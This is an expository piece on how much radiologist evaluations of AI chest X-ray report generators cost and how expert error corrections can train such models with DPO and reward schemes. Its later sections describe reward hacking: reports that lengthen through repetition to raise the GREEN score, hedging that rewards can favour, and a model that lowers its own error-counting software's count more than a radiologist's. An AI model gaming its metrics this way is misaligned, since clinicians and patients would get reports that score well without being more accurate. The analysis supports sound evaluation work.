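In the MAIRA-X study by Sharma and colleagues, three readers graded two reports on each of 600 cases, which makes 3,600 readings. The first evaluation round in the Flamingo-CXR preprint by Tanno and colleagues had 554 cases. Each case needed one preference judgment and two error corrections, one for each report, and two readers did each task. This design implies 554 × 3 × 2 = 3,324 readings, not counting the later comparison of edited drafts.

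The table gives the same arithmetic for other studies. The last column assumes that the readers shared the work equally.

| Study | Calculation | Readings | Readings per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAIRA-2* review | 20 reports × 1 reader | 20 | 20 |
| Flamingo-CXR preprint, first round | 554 cases × 3 judgments × 2 readers | 3,324 | 208 |
| MAIRA-X | 600 cases × 2 reports × 3 readers | 3,600 | 400 |
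| Lim and colleagues | 478 cases × 6 reports × 3 readers | 8,604 | 2,868 |
| Hong and colleagues | 2,145 cases × 3 reports × 4 readers | 25,740 | 6,435 |

### How long a reading takes

Few researchers publish how long their readers took. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the 2026 multicentre study, is an exception. Three radiologists each searched 300 reports for errors and classified the ones they found.

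| Radiologist's experience | Seconds per X-ray report | Seconds per CT report | Seconds per MRI report | Errors found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28.8 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 67% |
| 6 years | 33.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 53% |
| 3 years | 37.2 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 45% |

The radiologists saw only the text, so these times are a rough lower bound for readers who must also check a report against a scan. The bound is rough because every report in the test contained an error, and a clean report may take less time. CT and MRI reports took more than twice as long as X-ray reports, even though the radiologists didn't have to scroll through hundreds of images.

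Estimates of how long it takes to read a chest X-ray vary. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites one study in which radiologists without AI took 34.2 seconds per X-ray and another, of 18,680 X-rays, in which they took 14.8 seconds. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, radiologists without AI took a median of two minutes to produce a chest X-ray report.

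The 34 seconds for the image and 33 for the text add up to a little over a minute. Readers in an evaluation may also have to compare the image with an earlier X-ray, judge the significance of each error and type a correction. The budget below therefore uses an estimate of two minutes per reading, but a pilot with the actual readers and software would give a better one.

### A worked budget

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average pay of American radiologists at $170.17 an hour in May 2023. Wagedex's *Radiologists in Illinois*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives a national median of $420,860 a year for May 2025, or about $202 an hour for a 2,080-hour year. Pay also varies by workplace. Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist pay, by workplace* lists averages of $218.40 an hour in outpatient care centers and $123.64 in scientific research services.

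The following budget is for a study the size of MAIRA-X's, with every reader paid $200 an hour. Only the number of readings comes directly from that study's design. The hours for training, software and data, and the $75 hourly rate for technical staff, are assumptions with no published source.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 3,600 readings at 2 minutes | 120 | $24,000 |
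| Training | 9 readers for 3 hours each | 27 | $5,400 |
| Adjudication | 3 readers, 137 reports, 2 minutes each | 14 | $2,700 |
| Software | Adapting an image viewer | 80 | $6,000 |
| Data access and preparation | Approvals, removal of patients' details | 40 | $3,000 |
| Total | | 281 | $41,100 |

The 137 reports for adjudication are an upper limit, calculated by applying the critical-error rates of 4.6% and 3.0% to 1,800 readings each and assuming that no two readers flagged the same report.

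The result depends most on the time per reading. At 33 seconds, the text-only average for X-ray reports, the total would be about $22,000, and at five minutes it would be about $81,000. At the 2023 average wage instead of $200 an hour, grading would cost about $20,400. None of these figures includes employee benefits or the higher fees a hospital might pay for after-hours work. American wages are also a poor guide to the cost of the Flamingo-CXR study, whose readers worked in India.

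In some studies, readers get no extra pay because they are co-authors, but their hospital still loses the time they spend on the evaluation. At two minutes per report, 120 hours would be enough to report 3,600 patients' X-rays.

Training readers and giving them access to patient data adds work to an evaluation. All 16 Flamingo-CXR readers had to complete a research-training course before they could grade the MIMIC-CXR cases, and an expert tested the software before the main evaluation. At Mayo Clinic, the software that hid patients' details placed black or white boxes over parts of the images. Readers could flag an X-ray as unreadable if a box covered something important, so protecting privacy can also reduce the number of usable cases.

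### Ways to spend less

The table compares cheaper ways to grade the same 1,200 reports, assuming two minutes per reading and the error rates from the MAIRA-X study. The bureau doesn't list residents' pay separately, so their assumed pay is $38.34 an hour, the 10th percentile for radiologists.

| Design | Readings | Grading cost | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers for every report | 3,600 | $24,000 | |
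| Two readers for every report | 2,400 | $16,000 | About a quarter of the flagged sentences |
| One reader for every report | 1,200 | $8,000 | More than half of the flagged sentences, and any measure of agreement |
| One reader, then a second for flagged reports | 1,417 | $9,400 | Errors that the first reader missed |
| A resident, then a radiologist for flagged reports | 1,417 | $3,000 | Errors that the resident missed |

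Using fewer readers loses flagged sentences, as the second and third rows show, because the MAIRA-X readers often disagreed. Of 671 flagged sentences, 553 were flagged by only one of the three readers. Dropping one reader at random would have lost about a third of those 553, or 184 sentences. A single reader would have flagged between 263 and 302 of the 671. Some of the lost flags would have been false alarms or matters of opinion. The average error rate per reading would stay about the same, and the money saved could pay for including more patients. A single reader is therefore a reasonable choice for estimating the average error rate, but finding as many errors as possible takes more readers.

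A second reader could review only the reports that the first reader flags for a change. Readers asked for a change in 20.6% of readings of MAIRA-X's reports and 15.5% of readings of the originals. At those rates, if one person graded all 1,200 reports, about 217 would go to a second reader. As in the MAIRA-X consensus review, reviewing only flagged reports could lower the error rate but not raise it. Including a few unflagged reports without labeling them would reveal some of the errors the first reader missed and keep the second reader from assuming that every report had been flagged.

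In the report-checking study, the radiologist with three years' experience was the slowest and found the fewest errors, spending 134 seconds for each error correctly identified, compared with 75 for the most experienced radiologist. If residents did the first pass, their lower pay could more than make up for the extra time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of missed errors. Three readers are too few to separate the effect of experience from individual ability.

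A study graded only by residents could make a model look closer to radiologists than it would if senior radiologists did the grading. In the MAIRA-X study, both groups scored the original reports higher than the generated ones, but the gap was larger among the senior radiologists.

Enriched sampling, which means choosing cases with a rare finding, saves more than any change in the number of readers. With two reports per X-ray and one reader, grading the 6,250 random X-rays needed to find 50 pneumothoraces at the Northwestern rate would cost about $83,000. Grading 50 selected cases would cost about $670, but researchers would have to reweight the results to estimate an overall error rate.

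How researchers find cases can also bias the comparison. If they search the original reports for the word "pneumothorax", they will miss every case the radiologist overlooked. Radiologists will then appear to detect this finding almost perfectly, while the generated reports can still omit it. Researchers can reduce this bias by searching CT reports or later X-rays instead.

**Automatic screening.** In the earlier example, a labelling program screened 10,000 generated reports and readers graded only 400 of them. At two minutes each, grading 400 reports would cost about $2,700, compared with $67,000 for all 10,000. The weak point is the 8,000 unflagged reports. Readers graded 200 of these and found three significant errors, which is compatible with a rate between 0.3% and 4.3%, or about 25 to 350 errors in the whole group. Grading another 600 unflagged reports would cost $4,000 and, if the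 rate stayed the same, narrow the range to about 60 to 210.

Language models can make the screening very cheap. In the report-checking study, Qwen3, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 99% of the reports with an error, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained one. The researchers estimated a recurring cost of at most $0.00347 per report, or about $35 for 10,000. But the study covered only errors visible in the text, so Qwen3 could not have detected a missed pneumothorax in a report that was otherwise consistent.

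Researchers can use automatic scores to choose an even smaller sample, but reviewing it won't give them an error rate. *MAIRA-1* (2023) sorted all the test cases by an automatic score and reviewed the highest- and lowest-scoring ones with two consultant radiologists. The best-scoring cases were mostly X-rays without findings, whose reports follow a standard format. A review like this can suggest what to fix, but it leaves out the ordinary cases that score in the middle.

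### Paying again for each new version

An evaluation covers one version of a model, and developers may replace that version before others have finished testing it. MAIRA-1 appeared in November 2023, MAIRA-2 in June 2024 and MAIRA-X in November 2025. Lim and colleagues included MAIRA-2 in a comparison of five models published in 2026, after its developers had built MAIRA-X. Sharma and colleagues plan to keep improving MAIRA-X after deployment by adding more examples of misplaced tubes. If they do, the 4.6% critical-error rate will apply to an older version than the one in use.

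Changing a model's settings can alter its reports even without retraining. The Flamingo-CXR readers graded text from beam search, which builds several likely versions of a report and returns the most probable one it finds. For other tests, the researchers used nucleus sampling, which chooses each token at random from the most likely candidates. The same model can write different reports with the two methods, and the readers' grades cover only beam search. A new prompt or different cropping of the X-ray could also change the output, so hospitals need to know about these updates too.

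A repeat evaluation should cost less than the first because the software already exists and researchers can keep the grades of the original reports if they use the same X-rays. For a study like MAIRA-X's, reusing those grades would halve the grading to 1,800 readings and $12,000, although evaluating four updates a year would still cost $48,000. Researchers could save more by skipping reports whose text has not changed.

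Reusing cases has risks. Readers may have become stricter since the first study, which would make the new version look worse unless researchers include anchor cases. Developers may also adjust the model until it does well on those particular X-rays, so researchers should keep the cases private and replace some of them each time.

### What a small repeat study can detect

A small study can reveal a common new fault, such as a model that starts to invent earlier X-rays after an update. If the fault affects a share *p* of reports, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reports is

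$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Reports graded | Cost at 2 minutes each | Fault in 1% of reports | Fault in 3% | Fault in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $130 | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 100 | $670 | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | $2,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. If readers notice it only half the time, a fault in 10% of reports is as hard to find as an obvious one in 5%.

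A small study is much less useful for measuring changes in the rate of a rare error. Researchers would need about 470 independent reports from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in critical errors from 4.6% to 9.2%. With 100 reports, they could easily miss that increase.

Researchers can learn more from 100 cases by asking readers to choose between the old and new reports for each case. If readers truly prefer one version 65% of the time, with no ties, the study has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This shows whether readers notice an overall difference, but they could prefer the new version even if it occasionally makes a dangerous error.

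To test for a specific hazard, researchers can keep a separate set of difficult cases, such as X-rays with misplaced tubes. If the old version describes the tube's position correctly in half of them, about 90 X-rays per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% or a fall to 30%. The new grading would cost about $600.

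## Using radiologists' error annotations to train report generators

An expert evaluation can cost $40,000, and its error rates no longer apply once developers replace the model. The radiologists' annotations stay useful for longer because developers can train the next version on them. When a radiologist marks a wrong passage and types a replacement, developers get an example of text the model should avoid and the text it should have written instead.

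### From a marked passage to a training example

In an invented case, a report generator writes, "Feeding tube tip in the stomach. Heart moderately enlarged." A reader with the X-ray records three errors:

| Marked passage | Error type | Clinically significant | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stomach" | Wrong location | Yes | "lower oesophagus" |
| "moderately" | Wrong severity | No | "mildly" |
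| None (new sentence) | Omission | Yes | "Small left pneumothorax." |

The developers convert these annotations in four steps:

1. They retrieve everything the model received when it wrote the report, such as the X-ray, the reason for the examination and any earlier images. This is the input, *x*.
2. They insert the replacements, which gives "Feeding tube tip in the lower oesophagus. Small left pneumothorax. Heart mildly enlarged."
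3. They check that the corrected report reads naturally and doesn't contradict itself. If the draft also had an impression that placed the tube in the stomach, they would have to change that too.
4. They store the corrected report, *y*꜀, with the uncorrected one, *y*ᵤ, along with the position, type and significance of each error and codes for the reader and the patient.

A model trained on one-word corrections, like some in the Flamingo-CXR study, could learn to write fragments. A language model can expand each correction into a sentence, but a reader should confirm that the meaning is still right.

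If readers could not record omissions, the "corrected" report in this example would still lack the pneumothorax, and training on it would teach the model to leave such findings out.

### Fine-tuning on the corrected report

The simplest method is to continue ordinary training with the corrected report as the target. The developers adjust the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\log p(y_c\mid x)$$

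which makes the corrected report more probable. But seven of its 13 words were already in the draft, and in a full-length report with one error, almost all of them would be. Training therefore mostly reinforces text that the model already wrote, and the flawed report can become more probable along with the corrected one. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, cite an earlier experiment in which this happened.

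### Preference optimisation on the pair

Preference optimisation uses both reports. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *π*θ is the model in training, and *π*ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a report has become since then. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the corrected report is better. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller change is enough to make the loss low.

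At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose *β* = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected report and halves that of the uncorrected one. The expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss depends only on how much the probability of the corrected report changes relative to that of the uncorrected one. It can therefore fall even when both become less probable, for example if training halves the probability of the corrected report and cuts that of the uncorrected one to an eighth. Developers have to check that training hasn't made good reports less probable.

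Readers' preferences and acceptability ratings can also serve as training data. In a preference test, the report the reader chose replaces *y*꜀. Acceptability ratings do not come in pairs, but they could be used with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Hein and colleagues also tested and which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each report. Preferences reflect style as well as accuracy, so a model trained on them may learn to write shorter sentences without making fewer errors.

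### A reward from error counts

A third method gives each report a score based on its errors:

$$r=-(a\times S+b\times I)$$

*S* is the number of clinically significant errors, *I* is the number of insignificant ones, and *a* and *b* are their weights. Suppose Report A has one significant error and Report B has four insignificant ones. If both weights are 1, Report A scores −1 and Report B scores −4, so training favours Report A. If the weights are 5 and 1, Report A scores −5 and Report B still scores −4, so training favours Report B. Training favours Report B whenever a significant error counts for more than four insignificant ones.

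This is a clinical decision, so the clinicians who will use the reports should set the weights. A radiologist who edits every draft may care about insignificant errors because each takes time to fix. An emergency doctor who receives unedited reports will probably want a much higher weight on errors that could harm someone. Developers can ask these clinicians to choose between pairs of reports with known error counts, then find the weights that best predict their choices:

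$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sigma\big(a(S_B-S_A)+b(I_B-I_A)\big)$$

One weight for all significant errors may still be too simple, since *CRIMSON* points out that experts don't weigh all error types equally. Developers should fix the weights before they see any results, as with a non-inferiority margin.

The reward must count omissions as well. If readers could mark only wrong statements, a blank report would score 0, the highest possible value.

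Developers can use these scores to choose the better report in each pair for DPO, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new reports during training and receives a reward for each one. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their model write 16 reports for each X-ray and compared their rewards. Their training data covered about 560,000 examinations, so one pass would produce almost 9 million reports. At two minutes per report, radiologists would need about 300,000 hours to check them, so software has to count the errors.

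### Penalties on the marked words

Standard DPO treats the uncorrected report as worse overall, although most of its words may be right. Words before the first difference have the same probability in both reports, so they cancel out of the loss. Shared words after that point don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, concentrated training on the relevant passages instead. In the DPO formula, they replaced the log-probability of each report with a weighted sum:

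$$f(\pi,y,x)=\sum_i w_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here *y*ᵢ is a piece of the report. Its weight *w*ᵢ is 1 if the piece is relevant and *γ* otherwise, where *γ* is a number from 0 to 1. Setting *γ* to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 counts only the relevant pieces.

Error annotations fit this method well because readers have already marked the passages. Developers could also vary the weights by severity, such as 1 for the wrong tube position and 0.2 for the overstated heart size. If the error is an omission, the uncorrected report has no words to penalise, but the sentence added to the corrected report can receive full weight.

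### Too few corrections, and some of them wrong

Expert evaluations produce few training examples. In the MAIRA-X study by Sharma and colleagues, reviewers flagged only 671 sentences across 3,600 readings, and 302 of those came from radiologists' original reports, so they are not examples of the model's mistakes. Reviewers found a critical error in only about 83 readings of MAIRA-X's reports.

Banerjee and colleagues used 19,806 pairs of reports to train their model against one kind of error. If readers requested changes as often as the Mayo readers did for MAIRA-X's reports, collecting that many corrected reports would take about 96,000 readings. At two minutes per reading and $200 an hour, this would cost about $640,000.

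Developers can show the corrections made by only one reader to another radiologist and drop those that the second radiologist rejects or considers a matter of style. This is better than keeping only the 118 sentences on which at least two readers agreed, which would remove many false alarms but also every real error that only one reader noticed.

Developers need to remove corrections that depend on information the model didn't have. A radiologist who has seen a patient's CT scan might add a nodule to the X-ray report even though it is invisible on the X-ray. A model trained on that correction may learn to report nodules that don't appear in the image.

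In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 30,000 clinical notes that a commercial product had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. Such edits may be correct, since the clinician may know something that nobody mentioned in the recording.

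Clinicians' real edits are not publicly available, so the researchers simulated them for hospital discharge summaries. They used 5,821 hospital admissions and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, edit each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable. The 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each, so checking even simulated edits can be slow.

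Jeong and colleagues then trained three small language models on the edited summaries. Training on all the edits made their summaries more similar to the clinicians' own, but also increased unsupported content. The researchers also split each revision into single edits, classified them, and reversed those that the input didn't support or that reflected personal style. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. A developer of chest X-ray software could use the same procedure, although the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with real edits or images.

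In hospitals where residents draft reports, the changes that senior radiologists make before signing already provide another source of corrections. *RADAR* (2026), which tests how well models review CT reports, used GPT-4o to find the differences between preliminary and final reports. A senior radiologist then rejected GPT-4o's mistakes, added differences it had missed and rewrote each difference as a short edit. *RADAR* excludes edits about change since an earlier examination because they can't be checked against a single scan.

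### Soft labels

Developers don't have to treat every correction as either certain or worthless. Let *z* be the expression in brackets in the DPO loss, and *q* the estimated probability that the correction is right. The loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-q\log\sigma(z)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-z)$$

If *q* is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as *z* increases. If *q* is two-thirds, the loss is lowest at *z* = 0.69, so an uncertain correction changes the model less than a certain one.

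Setting *q* to the share of readers who flagged the sentence can train the model to favour the uncorrected report. If one reader in three flags an error, *q* would be one-third and training would favour the uncorrected report, even though the other two readers may have missed the error. This would apply to most of the flagged sentences in the MAIRA-X study.

Estimating *q* from a second review is safer. The senior radiologists' review in the MAIRA-X study lowered the model's critical-error rate by about a third, which suggests a *q* of very roughly two-thirds for critical errors.

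### Keeping the test patients separate

A model can appear to improve because it has already seen the patients on whom developers test it. Sharma and colleagues had 3.1 million studies from 806,000 patients, or almost four per patient. If developers randomly assign 80% of studies to training, and a patient has four, a test study from that patient has a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set:

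$$1-0.2^3=0.992$$

If a patient's X-rays appear in both the training and test sets, the model could recognise an old scar or pacemaker instead of interpreting the new X-ray. Developers should therefore put all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. Every reader's corrections of those X-rays must also go in that set, because one reader's correction may reveal another's.

Once developers have trained a model on radiologists' corrections to the evaluation cases, those cases are no longer suitable for a final test. If a set has only 600 cases, training on 400 leaves 200 for testing, which is too few to detect a small change in critical errors. It also helps to have different radiologists grade the test cases, because a model trained on one group's corrections may have learned that group's habits.

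### GREEN as a substitute annotator

Developers can extend a small set of expert annotations by training a second model to find errors as a radiologist would. GREEN, an early example from 2024, uses the six error categories from ReXVal. Ostmeier and colleagues assembled 100,000 pairs of reports, partly by shuffling sentences, changing findings or matching reports from different patients. They had GPT-4 list the errors in each pair, then trained a smaller model on its answers. They used radiologists' judgments to test GREEN but not to train it.

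The GREEN score is

$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}$$

or 0 if no findings match. Insignificant errors have no effect, which corresponds to setting *b* to 0 in the reward above. On the 200 ReXVal pairs, GREEN's count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.83 between two radiologists.

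In a separate test, two radiologists each chose the better of two generated reports for 100 chest X-rays. The researchers excluded cases on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score in 62% of the remaining cases (95% interval 49% to 75%). The interval's width suggests that only 50 to 60 cases remained. Agreement with the radiologists was 57% when GREEN's error counts were compared instead, and 68% when GPT-4 replaced the smaller model in calculating the GREEN score, but the intervals overlap.

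At 62% accuracy, 38 of every 100 training pairs would teach the model to prefer the wrong report. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias, such as favouring long reports, doesn't. Accuracy should be higher when developers pair a very high-scoring report with a very low-scoring one.

GREEN's main advantage is its speed. It can process a report in about one second on a single graphics processor, so four reports on each of 148,000 X-rays would take about a week. Radiologists spending two minutes per report would need almost 20,000 hours.

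Developers can have a radiologist check a sample of such labels before training on them. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), a radiologist who had the X-ray and the original report checked 35 pairs edited by a language model for each condition. The edits were mostly correct in two of the groups checked, true negatives and cases without a label for the condition. The check did not measure omissions already present in the original report, because the radiologist had to overlook them.

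### What developers have trained so far

In the following chest X-ray experiments, researchers trained on labels produced by software rather than on errors marked by radiologists, who usually judged only the results. Hein and colleagues describe collecting radiologists' preferences on a large scale as prohibitively expensive. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) similarly uses automatic metrics in place of radiologists' preferences.

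Banerjee and colleagues wanted to stop a model from referring to earlier scans it had never received. They used GPT-4 to edit such references out of almost 20,000 reports by deleting a sentence or rewording it, for example from "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". They then treated the edited report as preferred and the original as rejected. GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references, so many of the preferred reports still referred to earlier scans.

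For CheXalign, Hein and colleagues had two existing models, CheXagent and CheXagent-2, write four reports on each X-ray. They scored the reports against the original report using either GREEN or BERTScore, which compares meaning. They then labeled the highest-scoring report as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

Liu and colleagues trained their model, UniRG-CXR, by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first reward combined three automatic metrics. The second added 1/(number of errors + 1), with a language model counting the errors. This term treats all counted errors alike. It rises by 0.5 when UniRG-CXR removes a report's only error but by 0.05 when it reduces four errors to three, so it adds little reward for improving the worst reports.

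*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) builds its preference pairs by random sampling instead of using radiologists' preferences. The table also includes the discharge-summary experiment.

| Experiment | Source of training labels | What clinicians judged |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | GPT-4's edits of original reports | Reports on 33 studies, before and after training |
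| Hein and colleagues | GREEN or BERTScore | Reports on three cases, before and after training |
| Liu and colleagues | Automatic metrics and a language model's error counts | UniRG-CXR against three other models |
| *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* | Random sampling | Reports on 100 cases, before and after training |
| Jeong and colleagues | Simulated edits based on clinicians' summaries | 25 of the simulated edits |

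### Longer reports that score better

Hein and colleagues trained CheXagent by DPO and chose the settings with the best GREEN score. The score rose from 0.25 to 0.33, but the model's average report grew from 56 to 140 words, compared with 58 for the original reports, and most of the extra text was repetition.

GREEN's formula may explain why repetition raises the score. A report with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 3/5, or 0.60. If it repeats two of the correct findings and GREEN counts them again, it scores 5/7, or 0.71, with the same two errors.

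The researchers then introduced a length-controlled score, which divides GREEN by the ratio of the generated report's length to the original's when the generated report is longer. Choosing the settings with this score reduced the average length to 69 words. However, a generated report that correctly describes more than a terse original also loses points. Developers could instead count each finding once, however often the report repeats it.

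CheXagent-2's reports also got longer after training, but only from 47 to 61 words, which is close to the length of the originals. Some of the added text may therefore have been useful.

### Hedging and lost findings

A reward for avoiding serious errors can also encourage a model to avoid clear statements. Suppose that a wrong statement about pneumonia counts as a significant error, while "pneumonia not excluded" counts as an insignificant one whether or not the patient has it. If the chance of pneumonia is 30%, the average penalties are:

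| Report | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| "No pneumonia" | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| "Pneumonia not excluded" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model does best by denying pneumonia when the weights are equal, and by hedging when they are 5 and 1. Hedging may be reasonable when the chance of pneumonia is 30%, but with weights of 20 and 1, it would be the best choice whenever that chance was between 5% and 95%. A doctor who read "not excluded" in almost every report would learn nothing from the phrase. Clinicians who set the weights therefore also need to decide when a hedge is justified and how to penalise one that isn't.

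In one of the three published CheXalign examples, the trained model wrote that an opacity could be atelectasis but that infection was not excluded, although the original report described no definite consolidation. Three examples are too few to tell whether training made such hedges more common.

Rare findings can disappear for a related reason. If *p* is the probability that a finding is present, *c*false the penalty for a false alarm and *c*missed the penalty for an omission, the model does better by mentioning the finding only if

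$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{missed}}}$$

If training penalizes misses and false alarms equally, the model reports a finding only when its estimated probability is above 50%, which may seldom happen for a subtle fracture. If training penalizes a missed pneumothorax nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the model will report more pneumothoraces but also more false alarms.

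Hein and colleagues published results for each finding, which show losses that the averages conceal. After DPO training with labels from BERTScore, CheXagent-2 had these CheXbert F1 scores:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 categories pooled | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Equal weight for each category | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Fracture | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Consolidation | 23.5 | 12.7 |
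| Pneumonia | 28.4 | 6.6 |

The pooled score improved because common findings contribute most to it. With labels from GREEN instead, the pneumonia score rose to 32.5, but the fracture score fell further, to 25.5. These results come from single training runs, and scores for uncommon findings can vary a lot. The scores measure agreement with the original reports, so some apparent losses may be cases where the generated report correctly disagreed with the original.

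### Gains that readers do not confirm

Banerjee and colleagues compared automatic results with blinded expert judgments on the same five versions of their model. A radiologist or radiology resident checked each version's reports on 33 studies against the original reports. The first two columns come from software and the last two from the experts.

| Version | References to earlier scans per report | RadGraph F1 | References per report, expert count | Reports with a major error |
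|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 61% |
| Standard DPO (*γ* = 1) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 64% |
| Weighted DPO (*γ* = 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 85% |
| Weighted DPO (*γ* = 0) | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 70% |

With *γ* = 0.5, DPO reduced the invented references by a factor of 3.2 by the experts' count and 4.8 by the software's. The software searched for words such as "stable" and "new", and when its count differed from the experts', it was usually too high.

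Fine-tuning on the edited reports improved RadGraph F1 by 30%, but the number of reports in which the experts found a major error fell only from 21 to 20 out of 33. A developer relying on RadGraph F1 alone would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

The version with the fewest invented references had the most major errors, 28 in 33 reports. The researchers describe its accuracy as slightly worse, which seems too mild for a rise of 21 percentage points. The sample is small, so the difference could be due to chance, but RadGraph F1 also fell significantly for this version. The result doesn't show that giving other words half weight (*γ* = 0.5) is harmful in general, since the weights on either side, *γ* = 0 and *γ* = 1, both did better. Something particular to that training run may have been responsible.

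Radiologists sometimes confirm that training improved the reports. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, a radiologist with 15 years' experience compared reports from before and after training on 100 MIMIC-CXR cases, preferring the new version in 33 and the old one in seven, with 60 ties. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good. On X-rays from the Indiana University collection, however, the same model's RadGraph score fell slightly after training, from 0.212 to 0.203. The two results don't contradict each other because they come from different cases, but a developer who had only the RadGraph result might have abandoned a useful change.

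Liu and colleagues had four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India grade reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models, using the current and previous X-rays.

| | UniRG-CXR | GPT-5 | MedVersa | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating out of 5 | 3.92 | 3.77 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| All errors per report | 2.49 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Clinically significant false statements | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
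| Clinically significant omissions | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR had the best results but still averaged more than one clinically significant error per report. Three-quarters of these errors were omissions. Compared with GPT-5, it made about 40% fewer significant false statements but only 10% fewer significant omissions.

The comparison also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the models differ in size, design and training data, and the radiologists did not grade UniRG-CXR as it was before that stage. In a separate test, the number of errors fell steadily only when the researchers included the error-count reward. But they counted errors with the same software that supplied the reward, so the model may have learned to reduce the software's count more than it would reduce a radiologist's. The researchers tried to limit this by penalising large departures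 from the first-stage model.

### How to test whether expert annotations help

To find out whether radiologists' annotations are worth their cost as training data, developers could compare three versions of the same model: one trained on expert corrections of, say, 2,000 reports, one trained on software-made corrections of the same reports, and one left unchanged. If the first version did no better than the second, the money would be better spent on testing. A fourth version, trained on 100,000 software-made corrections, would show whether quantity can make up for lower quality.

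Radiologists who did not write the corrections would then grade all the versions on new patients, without knowing which was which. They would need the X-rays as well as the original reports, because a model trained to match the originals may also have learned their mistakes. The study would have to be large to measure a change in rare errors. *DobicVLM* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 reports, but used only 69 cases for its blinded expert evaluation because of the cost of board-certified radiologists. At a critical-error rate of 4.6%, about three of 69 reports would contain a critical error, so halving the rate would prevent only one or two.
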